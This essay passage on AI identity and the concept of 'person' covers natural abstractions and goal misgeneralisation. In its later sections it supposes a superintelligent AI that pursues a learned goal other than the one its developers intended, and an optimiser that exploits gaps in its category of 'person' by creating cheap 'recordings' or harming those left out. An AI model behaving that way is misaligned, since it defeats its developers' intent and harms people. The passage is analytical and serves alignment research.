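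Beckmann and Butlin think the switch to a new model ends one candidate mind and starts another, because a model carries forward much more than the words of the conversation. Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 separate streams of information from the previous 100 tokens when it processes the 101st, but a new model would have to start again from the transcript. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks there is too little continuity for any lasting subject and calls the character an illusion.

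*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that researchers who start from a model's mechanisms can arrive at candidates for that identity, such as regions in the space of activations, that don't match most people's idea of an AI. Something similar could happen to "person". A machine that understood brains much better than we do might find that the most useful units for predicting human behaviour were smaller or larger than a person.

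Beckmann and Butlin also observe that people have different reasons for asking where one AI mind ends and another begins. Someone who wants to predict behavior looks for a coherent set of beliefs and desires, while someone concerned with welfare looks for interests that could go well or badly. If an airline's assistant promises a refund, the customer wants to know who will pay, and finding the activations that produced the promise wouldn't help. The natural answer is the airline, which deployed the assistant and has the money.

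A predictor with limited computing power therefore has good reason to keep the psychological sense, at least for creatures whose memories and aims are as unified as ours. Dennett's Martians could manage without it because they calculate everything from physics. The limited predictor also has some reason to keep the biological sense, since doctors and epidemiologists need to know about living bodies. The third sense depends on norms. A machine could learn how courts have assigned responsibility so far, but no court has ruled on Ada's copy. It could try to predict what people would decide, but their decision might depend on who explained the case to them, and the machine might be the one explaining it.

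### The best case for stability

John Wentworth gives a reason to expect a more capable mind to keep our concepts. In his AXRP interview, he describes the agents people care about as ones that influence things far away. On this view, an agent can do this only through natural abstractions, the few quantities that still matter at a distance, so a more powerful agent depends on them as much as a weak one does.

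He adds that people mostly value things at this level, such as trees and windows, rather than quantum fields. If that is right, an ontological crisis need not be serious. A goal about trees would survive a revolution in physics, as temperature did, because trees would still be there. The goal in de Blanc's example failed because its programmers tied it to atoms.

Wentworth concedes that good performance alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will use natural abstractions. A system could scramble its inputs, work on the scrambled version and unscramble the result, and it would perform just as well. He expects training to favour strategies that keep working when the data change slightly, and thinks these will tend to use natural abstractions. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a consistent finding that neural networks can memorise random labels for random images but take longer to do so than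 to learn real ones.

Category boundaries can still move, as they did when biologists reclassified whales after learning to read genomes. But people can still see that a whale is shaped like a fish, and an AI with a better theory of minds could likewise recover our older categories of "agent" and "person".

I think Wentworth's argument is stronger for "agent" than for "person". He suggests that a word lacks a natural abstraction if people keep confusing one another when they use it, because each has a slightly different concept. People often confuse one another in this way when they argue about whether a fetus or a patient in a permanent coma is a person, as we would expect if "person" combines a natural category with a decision about whom to protect.

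### The best case for divergence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the opposing case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligent AI to understand very well what people mean, but they worry that it will want something else, because training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend.

One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. That taste had not changed by the time people invented sucralose, but they could now satisfy it without serving its original purpose. In the same way, a machine could learn a goal that only people satisfied during its training, then find something that satisfied it better once it could build new things.

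Wentworth could therefore be right about concepts while Yudkowsky and Soares are right about goals. A machine might use our concept of a person to predict us, while its goals depended on some other category that had merely coincided with ours. Finding the concept in a machine, for example with a probe, would not show that the machine's goals refer to that concept.

Small differences between two categories also matter more when a machine searches hard for the best option. Suppose a machine is designed to create as many contented persons as its budget allows, and its category of "person" matches ours on all but ten of a million possible designs. Its category includes those ten, which we would call elaborate recordings, and they cost a thousandth as much to run as any other design. A machine that picked a design at random would choose one of the ten only once in 100,000 times, but one that looked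 for the cheapest design would do so every time.

Prohibitions have the same weakness. If a machine looks for the most efficient plan that harms no person, it will favour plans that harm whoever its category of "person" leaves out. People make this mistake too, but they consider fewer plans, and most of those are familiar. Concepts with clear centres and fuzzy edges describe the world well because most things lie near a centre, but a powerful search has no tendency to stay near one.

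Which way the machine should err in unclear cases depends on the purpose, so a developer can't simply tell it to stick to clear ones. When the machine is deciding what to create, it should count only the clearest examples as persons, or it may fill the world with recordings. But it should include anyone who might be a person when deciding whom it must not harm, such as the patient in a coma and perhaps Ada's copy. No single boundary can serve both purposes well, even one drawn exactly where people would draw it.
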